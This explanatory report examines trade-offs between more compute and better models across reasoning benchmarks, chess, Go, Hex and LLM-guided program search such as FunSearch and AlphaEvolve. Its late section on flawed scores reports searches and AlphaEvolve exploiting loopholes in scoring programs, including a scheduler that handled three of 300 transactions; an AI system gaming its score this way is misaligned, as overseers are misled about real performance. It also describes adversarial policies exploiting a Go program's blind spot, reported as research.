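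These comparisons assume a checker that picks out the successful run. The HealthBench gain is the least reliable because the automatic grader overrated 17% of a sample of submissions by more than 0.2, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Taking the best of many noisy scores favours overrated submissions, and ten runs provide more chances for one to occur. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader almost never accepted a wrong answer.

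On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting one long run into several short runs, because they made better use of the long run. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

### When longer thinking hurts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which some models do worse the longer they reason. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

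In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which seemed plausible but predicted little. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

Some of these comparisons don't show whether longer reasoning causes the drop in accuracy. Gema and colleagues asked the models to think more or less in one set of experiments. In the other, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by the length of the reasoning. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy declined most clearly in the second set, but a model may reason for longer because it is already stuck, in which case cutting the reasoning short wouldn't help. When they asked Opus 4 to think more on those puzzles, its accuracy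 rose, fell and then recovered.

The same difficulty affects *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), which compares chains that a model wrote for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest chain raised average accuracy by 2 to 16 percentage points over a random choice. Across all the benchmarks, choosing the longest chain lowered it by 5 to 19 points. Whatever the cause, choosing the shortest chain is a simple way to select an answer without a checker.

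Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, and tested models from 2025. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. So longer thinking doesn't generally reduce accuracy, but a model that tends to focus on the wrong things can switch from a right answer to a wrong one when it reasons for longer.

### Finding an approach and carrying it out

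A long attempt at a proof can fail because the model never finds the right idea, or because it finds the idea and doesn't finish the argument. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, measured the two separately on 57 olympiad problems. They divided the work into blocks of 200,000 output tokens and let a run continue for up to eight blocks. If α is the chance of finding a workable approach in any one block, given that the model hasn't found one yet, and ε(j) is the chance of finishing the proof within j blocks of finding it (counting the block of discovery), then the chance of success within K blocks is

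s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) · ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

Suppose the model has a 10% chance (α) of finding the right approach in each block, and every proof takes exactly three blocks, including the one in which it finds the approach. One eight-block run succeeds if the model finds the approach by the sixth block, which has a 47% chance. With two four-block runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. Eight one-block runs always fail because each is too short to finish a proof. If the model instead always finishes in the block where it finds the approach, all three ways of dividing the eight blocks are equally likely to succeed. If it either finishes in that block or never does, eight separate runs are best because they let it abandon an approach it can't complete.

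To measure execution alone, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words and ran each problem three times. GPT-5.5 had little trouble carrying out a good idea, completing 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and 168 within eight blocks. Extra length helped Claude Opus 4.8 finish proofs even when it had the idea from the start, raising its total from 113 to 153.

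They also tested how much a sketch helps on the 35 problems from 2026 competitions. The last two columns cover runs that had no acceptable proof after three blocks and then got a fourth, with or without the sketch.

| Model | First block, no sketch | First block, with sketch | Fourth block, no sketch | Fourth block, with sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 3 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
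| GPT-5.4 | 41 of 105 | 81 of 105 | 8 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 of 105 | 73 of 105 | 3 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 of 105 | 48 of 105 | 1 of 71 | 17 of 71 |

When a run was stuck, a 25-word sketch of the right idea helped far more than another 200,000 tokens of the model's own thinking. Sketches from other problems didn't help. A sketch adds a small amount of better cognition, but it takes a lot of work to produce because somebody has to solve the problem first.

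The best use of further compute also depended on the model. Muse Spark did much better when it abandoned an unfinished attempt and started again, while Opus did slightly better when it continued. The formula was typically off by about 3 proofs in 171 on Opus's long runs, compared with 7 for a formula that treats each block as a fresh attempt. The first formula was less accurate for Muse Spark, predicting 78.5 successes for sets of four two-block runs when there were actually 93. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of the 50 they examined.

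### What pure speed buys

Running the same model on faster hardware doesn't change its chain of reasoning. Eight of those blocks, or 1.6 million tokens, take about nine hours at 50 tokens per second and 53 minutes at 500. With no deadline, both runs produce the same proof or fail in the same way.

When there is a deadline, a faster system can think for longer. In a four-and-a-half-hour olympiad session, the slower system gets through about 810,000 tokens, or four blocks, while the faster one can finish all eight. If the model would find its proof in the sixth block, only the faster system finds it in time. But if four blocks are enough, or if the model has begun to repeat itself by then, the extra speed doesn't improve the result.

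TerminalBench normally sets such deadlines, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues removed them and limited tokens instead. Under the normal rules, a model that wrote twice as fast could fit more tokens into each task, though less than twice as many, because part of the time is spent waiting for programs to run. The continued gains at 10 million tokens suggest that some of the extra tokens would be useful.

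Extra copies can't replace speed on a long chain of steps where each depends on the one before. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that hardware designers should work on processors that finish each step sooner and spend less time moving data, as well as on chips that do more steps in parallel.

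## Search in chess, Go and Hex

Game programs used extra thinking time to get better results long before language models did. A chess or Go program runs a *tree search*, which examines many possible continuations and works backwards from the best one to choose a move. Researchers can change how many positions a program examines without changing how well it evaluates each one, or vice versa, and then play matches to measure the effect. Board games therefore provide some of the cleanest measurements of the extent to which more cognition can replace better cognition.

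### Propose, look ahead, evaluate, back up

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, uses a neural network that produces two outputs for any position. One is a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and the other is an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a search that repeats four steps, 1,600 times per move during training:

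1. **Propose.** The network gives each legal move a probability.
2. **Look ahead.** The program follows a path of moves and replies, always taking the one with the highest score, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
3. **Evaluate.** The network estimates who will win from that position.
4. **Back up.** The program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path, reversing its sign at each turn because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

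At the end, the program favours the move it has visited most often.

The score in the second step is a move's average value so far plus a bonus for neglected moves. In a chess program described by Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the bonus is

1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. One move has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10 (on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), so it scores 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. Another has a probability of 0.1, five visits and an average of 0.05, and scores 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. The program looks at the second move next. If the move turns out badly, its average falls and the program soon stops visiting it.

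Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an older method that Stockfish, the strongest chess program today, still uses. The program follows moves and replies to a certain depth, on the assumption that each side picks its best option, and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Chess programmers count depth in *plies*, or single moves by one player.

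In both methods, more cognition means examining more positions. Better cognition means evaluating them more accurately, or proposing good moves more often.

Researchers usually report playing strength on the *Elo scale*. If one player is rated D points above another, the scale predicts that the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, will be

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

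In the Elo system, a player's expected score is 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. Only differences matter, so a rating from one list means little on another. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that the scale also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C.

### What another doubling buys in chess

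Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, published the classic experiments on search depth in 1982. He had copies of Belle play each other, with one searching a ply deeper. By a rule of thumb at the time, each doubling of speed added 100 rating points, so an extra ply should add about 250 if it multiplies the number of positions by about 5.5. The gain was roughly that large from four to six plies, but smaller at greater depths.

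Modern programs show the same decline. According to *Useful data*, a page of test results on the Stockfish project's wiki, an extra ply added 186 points at depth 9, 91 at depth 13 and 52 at depth 18. But a ply is no longer a stable unit of search. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, explained in the forum discussion *Computer Chess Strength* that today's programs skip far more branches, so an extra ply often takes less than twice the time and also adds less strength. To reach depth 49, Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17.

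Time is a better unit. In very fast games, where each player has ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, the wiki's figures imply that eight times as much time adds about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. With a minute per player, it adds 218 points, or 73 per doubling.

Braun trained a small chess network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and tested it with a wider range of search amounts.

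| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 399 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The ratings are uncertain by about 50 points either way. In the last two rows, the program also explored several paths at once, which makes each choice slightly less informed. Even so, the first thousand searches added almost four times as many points as the next 99,000.

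Part of this decline comes from chess itself, because a strong enough defender can usually draw. In the one-minute games, a copy of Stockfish with eight times as long as the other won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five. Once most games are draws, better moves hardly raise the score. The choice of openings matters for the same reason. Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced starting positions, but by only 72 from balanced ones with the same thinking time.

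### Faster hardware or a better evaluation

Belle could examine 160,000 positions per second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, and Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million. Deep Blue's designers expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points, a figure quoted in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). At that rate, the increase in speed from Belle to Deep Blue would add about 560 points, roughly the gap between a master and the world champion.

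Among the chess programs from 1957 to 2019 in the same paper, ten times as much computing power went with 242 more rating points. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. But programmers were also improving their software throughout those years, so the figure includes some of that progress.

Running new software on old hardware separates the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* rates Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 points on 2020 hardware and about 3,000 when slowed to the speed of a 1997 home computer. It estimates that a 1994 home computer running modern software could have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could therefore have replaced the supercomputer that beat him, although some of the software's improvement came from skipping more branches rather than judging positions better.

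Stockfish's switch to a neural network in 2020 isolates the effect of evaluation more closely. The program kept its search method, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, but a small network replaced a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. The network was slower, so the program examined only about half as many positions per second, yet its rating rose by at least 80 points, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In a later test on the Stockfish project's wiki, cutting the program's speed by 46% lowered its rating by 68 points. With the same number of positions examined, the new evaluation would therefore have added roughly 150 points, about as much as doubling the program's speed twice.

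The value of a better program also grows with thinking time. When Stockfish 17 has ten seconds per game, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to match it. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, eight times as long isn't enough, and the project estimates that Stockfish 14 would need 16 times. Newer language models similarly gained more than older ones from large token budgets on some tests. Stockfish is also still improving. Version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

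Computers now gain much of their power from additional processors, which search in parallel. In the one-minute games, Stockfish gained 179 points from eight processor threads and 218 from eight times as much time, so the threads were worth about 5.5 times as much time. Stockfish's threads share their results in memory as they search, so the loss is small compared with that of separate attempts by a language model, which cannot use each other's findings.

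### Why Go was harder

Go programs were no match for professionals in 1997 or for almost twenty years afterward. One reason is that a Go position has about 250 legal moves, while a chess position has about 35. At a hundred million positions per second, Deep Blue could examine ten billion in 100 seconds. If the program skips irrelevant branches as efficiently as possible, a search of that size reaches about 13 plies in chess but only about eight in Go.

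The bigger problem in Go was evaluation. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a usable estimate, because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. The value of a Go stone depends on whether its group will survive, which may remain unclear for dozens of moves, and nobody managed to write rules that judged this well. Deeper search can't make up for a bad evaluation, since it mostly finds positions that the evaluation scores too highly.

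AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, combined tree search with networks that had learned to propose moves and evaluate positions. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that it evaluated orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue.

AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search show how much its network and its search each contributed. The network was trained to predict the results of the program's own searches. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, at 3,055 Elo. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185. The gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. These odds are too lopsided to measure in direct games, so the estimate relies on results against players of intermediate strength. If the program examined at most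 20,000 positions in five seconds (a smaller version examined 1,600 in 0.4 seconds), each doubling of the number of positions added at least about 150 points on average.

Search therefore added a great deal of strength, but so did the network. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 ran its search on 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144. AlphaGo Zero's network would score about 37% against it without any search. In another experiment, with five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues gained more than 600 points from a better network design and around 600 more from merging the two networks into one. At 150 points per doubling of the positions searched, matching both gains through search alone would take around 250 times as many positions.

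### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how strong a chess program can become with hardly any search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish 16 rate 15 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. The network scores every legal move, typically about 30, and the program plays the highest-scoring one without considering the replies. In fast games on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

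Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included two other networks, each playing both with and without search.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero (400 searches) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (400 searches) | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16 (0.05 seconds per legal move) | – | 2,711 |

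AlphaZero succeeded AlphaGo Zero and plays several games, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same ideas. Without search, Leela's network came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 searches. A better network without search can therefore nearly match a weaker one that uses a few hundred searches, though it saves less computation if it is larger and needs more for each position.

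The network that imitated Stockfish finished about 410 points below it, so it did not learn everything that Stockfish finds by looking ahead. The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

### Training against search in Hex

Jones used Hex to measure directly how much search can make up for less training. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The game cannot end in a draw. It can be played on a board of any size, and perfect play is known for boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play each other.

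Ten times as much training compute added about 500 points, until play was perfect. Jones then varied the search, letting the same snapshots examine between one and 512 positions per move on the 9 × 9 board. Ten times as much training allowed him to cut the compute spent on search by a factor of about 15 without losing strength. A player with 1/d of the training compute therefore needs this many times as much search:

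15^(log₁₀ d) ≈ d^1.18

| Training deficit | Extra search needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 times | 15 times |
| 100 times | 225 times |
| 1,000 times | 3,375 times |

Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all positions.

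Which option uses less compute in total depends on how much the program will play. Suppose the full training run takes as much compute as a million of the stronger player's searches. The player with a hundredth of the training saves the equivalent of 990,000 searches in training but uses the equivalent of 224 extra searches on every move, so its total compute is lower for about the first 4,400 moves and higher after that.

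Training and search can substitute for each other only within limits. Once the better-trained player examines only one position per move, further training cannot reduce its search. More search also stops helping eventually, as each snapshot's strength levelled off when its search grew. Jones tested searches of up to 512 positions, so with networks of equal size, an opponent that needs 225 times as many positions stays within the tested range only if the better-trained player examines one or two. If the better-trained player examined 64, its opponent would need 14,400 and might stop improving before reaching that number.

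The trade-off between training and search might also differ in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similarly regular gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result doesn't cover search.

Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. The win rate is the same in a game where each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number wins. That game is like making repeated attempts with a perfect checker, and Jones suggests that Hex might reduce to picking the best from a pool of strategies. He adds that the matching win rates could be a coincidence.

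### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker used 14% as much training compute as KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

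The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. This cycle violates the assumption behind Elo ratings that a single number can describe each player's strength. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

More search helped only slowly. Wang and colleagues tested the first two KataGo versions in the table, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the other three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). After each defence, the researchers trained the attacker further against the defended program.

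| KataGo version or defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| May 2024, more of the same training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

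Increasing the undefended program's search from 4,096 to 10 million positions per move improved its rating against this attacker by about 460 points, or 135 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, KataGo would need about 16 times more search than 10 million positions to win half its games, and more than ten million times more to lose only one in a hundred. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so the second target would take more than a thousand years per move. The extrapolation is crude because the two largest searches were tested in only 50 games each, but it shows how much computation this repair would need, whereas simple advice protects a human beginner.

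Search helps so little here because the program averages the network's evaluations of many positions, and nearly all of them contain the same ring, which the network misjudges each time. The errors therefore don't cancel, just as voting among many attempts fails when a model usually makes the same mistake. Search corrects the error only when it reaches the capture. A large enough search would always do so in principle, but compensating for the network's error this way takes an extremely large amount of computation.

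Search defeated some attacks more easily. Against the program trained through nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training on examples also worked well against a known attack. After KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version that searched just 32 positions. But this training didn't protect against variations on the attack, even ones that human players find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues found that all three defences failed against newly trained attackers.

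### Why games flatter search

The rules of chess determine what each move leads to, so a search that looks twenty moves ahead examines positions that could arise. Most other planning depends on predictions that may be wrong. If each step of a forecast is right 99% of the time, a twenty-step forecast is entirely right 82% of the time, and a hundred-step forecast only 37%. As the search gets deeper, more of its effort goes to situations that will never happen.

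Simulating a game is also very fast. Braun's training run simulated an estimated 100 billion steps in two and a half days, or about 460,000 per second. His finished program does 100,000 searches in under five seconds. A researcher who needed a one-hour experiment to learn where each step leads would take more than 11 years to run 100,000 experiments one after another.

Every finished game has a definite result, so a program can learn to evaluate positions from millions of reliable examples. Research plans rarely have such a clear outcome, and it may take years to find out whether one was good. The choices in research are also harder to list. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that games have far fewer possible moves than a text has possible continuations.

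Finally, a player only has to do better than the opponent, so even a small improvement wins more games. In Hex, a player with twice the opponent's compute wins two games out of three. An unsolved problem sets a fixed standard, however, so doubling the search for a proof may still produce nothing.

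## Program search guided by an automatic score

For some hard problems, a computer can measure how good an imperfect solution is. For example, if the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius, a computer can score any arrangement by adding up the radii. A search can then keep each improvement and build on it instead of starting from scratch.

### What a check after every step saves

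Suppose again that a solution has k steps and that a model gets each one right with probability q. If the only check comes at the end, the model needs 1/q^k complete attempts on average. If a checker accepts or rejects each step before the model goes on, the model repeats only the steps it got wrong. Each step then takes 1/q tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of k/q single-step tries.

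| Steps (k) | Chance of getting each step right (q) | Tries at single steps, with a check after each | Complete attempts, with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 14 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 | about 10^15 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 71 | about 56 million |

With step checks, the weaker model needs 1.4 times as many tries as the stronger one, however long the solution is. Without step checks, the ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps, as in the earlier example.

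Scientific hypotheses show a similar pattern. *MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) used AI models to split each of 108,717 papers, mostly in biology and medicine, into a research question, a hypothesis and the "inspirations" behind the hypothesis, which are ideas from work cited in the paper. It then tested whether a model with 32 billion parameters could recover each hypothesis, either in one go or one inspiration at a time.

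| Inspirations needed | Whole hypothesis in one attempt | Picking the right paper out of 15 | Writing one part, given the right paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.46% | 28% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.17% | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.23% | 24% | 26% |

Success in one attempt fell by a factor of 41 between one inspiration and three, while success on the separate steps hardly changed. (If each inspiration had independently had a 9.46% chance, the rate for three would have been 0.08%, so the actual fall was somewhat slower than the simple formula predicts.)

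Taking more samples didn't make up for this. For each of 109 papers, a smaller model wrote about 9,500 complete hypotheses. A judge model compared them with a hypothesis that Yang and Bing's step-by-step method had built from the correct inspirations. Only 38.5% of the papers got a sample that the judge rated at least as good, and that share had stopped rising. The share was about 53% for papers with one inspiration and 8% for those with three. As with repeated attempts at benchmark problems, the early samples had covered the easy cases.

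The step-by-step method completed all 109 papers with a budget of about 6,000 model calls each, but the comparison favours it. Its search for an inspiration stopped when it reached the paper the scientists had cited, a signal that a researcher with a new question doesn't have. Its model had also received extra training for the task.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In some parts of mathematics, a short program can provide the feedback. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used such a program to work on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, so that no three lie on a line (lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other). In eight dimensions the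 grid has 6,561 points. Finding a large set is hard, but a computer can easily check that a set is valid and count its points.

The researchers wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch only had to find a good rule for assigning the priorities. It started with a rule that gave every point the same priority, and repeated four steps:

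1. Pick two programs from a pool, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. Show both to a language model, the better one last, and have it write the next version.
3. Run the new program and count the points in the set it builds. If it crashes, takes too long or builds an invalid set, throw it away.
4. Otherwise, add it to the pool.

FunSearch divides the pool into separate "islands" whose programs don't mix. From time to time it clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from one of the others. This makes the whole search less likely to get stuck on one approach.

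FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The search took on the order of a million samples from the model. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports that 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, about 24 runs would give an even chance of success. Two million samples on a related problem cost an estimated $800 to $1,400.

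The researchers also used that related problem, whose best possible solution has 3,003 elements, to test what each part of the system contributed. The full system found a complete solution in two of five runs. When the model saw only the starting program every time, all five runs failed. Runs with StarCoder, a somewhat weaker model, also failed, although their results still improved on earlier work. When the researchers replaced the language model with random edits to the code, the runs tried more than 50 million programs, 25 times as many as with the model, and levelled off at least 240 elements short. Even with an automatic score, the extra tries didn't make up for the lack of a model that can write sensible code.

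### AlphaEvolve and better proposals

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can edit whole files of code, shows the model more of its earlier results, and can use up to about 100 hours of computing to test one program. The system used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for most suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

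AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The new method also works for larger matrices by treating them as blocks. AlphaEvolve found it by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. If each change had a 1% chance of appearing in a given try, finding them one at a time would take about 1,500 tries, while finding all 15 at once would take 10^30.

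AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that the system had improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing data, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It has better models, but it also has better prompts and testing and can change more code, so the models alone may not explain the difference. Novikov and colleagues therefore changed one part at a time on the matrix problem, with the same budget. Using only a small model made the results significantly worse, and so did starting from the same program every time. They did not measure how much more budget the small model would have needed to catch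 up.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how many calls to a weaker model can replace a call to a stronger one. The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. On one fairly easy problem about inequalities, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. It was still the better buy because its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower, and beating the published record cost a few dollars. On harder problems, the ratio of calls tended to be larger. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite space such that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The number of extra calls needed therefore seems to grow with difficulty, and on some problems no number of calls to the cheap model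 may be enough.

Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, possibly because the weaker models produced different approaches. Running more searches in parallel saved time but not money. AlphaEvolve beat the record much sooner with 20 threads that shared their best results than with two, but it made more calls in total.

A little knowledge could have a larger effect than either. In one version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve had settled on constructions much worse than the best known. Georgiev and colleagues then told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the known size to within a small error. The system also did much better when used by experts on the problem than by other users.

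### Whether evolution beats fresh attempts

Several studies in 2026 examined how much the evolutionary loop itself contributes, as opposed to the model and the score. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave three methods $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Fresh, independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four problems. A simple method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs did so on six. (ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.)

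Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. On one inequality, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large.

Evolution also uses more compute per program, because each prompt includes earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that an evolved program took about six times as many tokens as a fresh one. They compared three evolutionary methods with fresh sampling on five tasks at equal token budgets. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, evolution's advantage was 5% or less. It was 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so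 that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

Oved and colleagues explain that on the Heilbronn problem, editing a good program keeps improving the result for a long time. This fits the k-step example, since feedback saves little when a model can write a good solution in one attempt but a great deal when the solution takes many steps. By the end of the comparison, fresh sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still gaining, so larger budgets would probably have increased evolution's lead.

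Even a simple loop can work well. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program so far and asked a small open model to improve it. After about 7,000 samples, the total radius in the 26-circle problem reached 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The method also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on a second problem. But the models were newer than AlphaEvolve's, so they weren't necessarily less capable, despite their small size.

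### Searches that stall

On a third problem, about sums and differences of whole numbers, Beck and colleagues' loop reached a score of 1.1095 after about 1,000 samples. None of the methods they tried beat that score with 38,400 samples, while AlphaEvolve reached 1.1584. ShinkaEvolve also stopped at 1.1095 in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, but fresh samples from the same family of models reached 1.1237, so the problem did not impose that limit. A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck where every small change lowers the score, even though a completely different solution would be better.

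In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such stalls in the records of 121 runs. Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same branch. Much of the later progress on mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers. When the researchers automatically tuned the numerical settings of programs from the middle of a run, with just 24 tests each, the result matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases.

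*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer ones depends on the task, the method and the size of the budget, so a longer run isn't always the best choice.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A search finds whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the scoring program. In one task from Oved and colleagues' token comparison, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions. The winning program appeared to be five times as good as the best fresh sample, but it had scheduled only three transactions. Once the researchers required all 300, the advantage fell to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, because evolution had kept copying it.

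The more programs a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the score. If one program in 10,000 does so, a search that tries 1,000 programs has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a search that tries 100,000 almost certainly will. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, for example when the scoring program checked a condition only at certain points instead of everywhere.

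A score can also be correct but too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs from a set of coding contests on private test cases the search hadn't used. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's score rose on the public cases, but its result on the private ones fell by 1,610 rating points.

### Problems without a graded score

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score for every program, so it can't be used where a person has to carry out the experiments. The score also has to distinguish between better and worse failures. In one problem, where the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other, a count of touching pairs wouldn't improve if two cylinders moved closer together but still didn't touch. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances instead, which made the search faster and more successful.

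Designing such a score takes expertise. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

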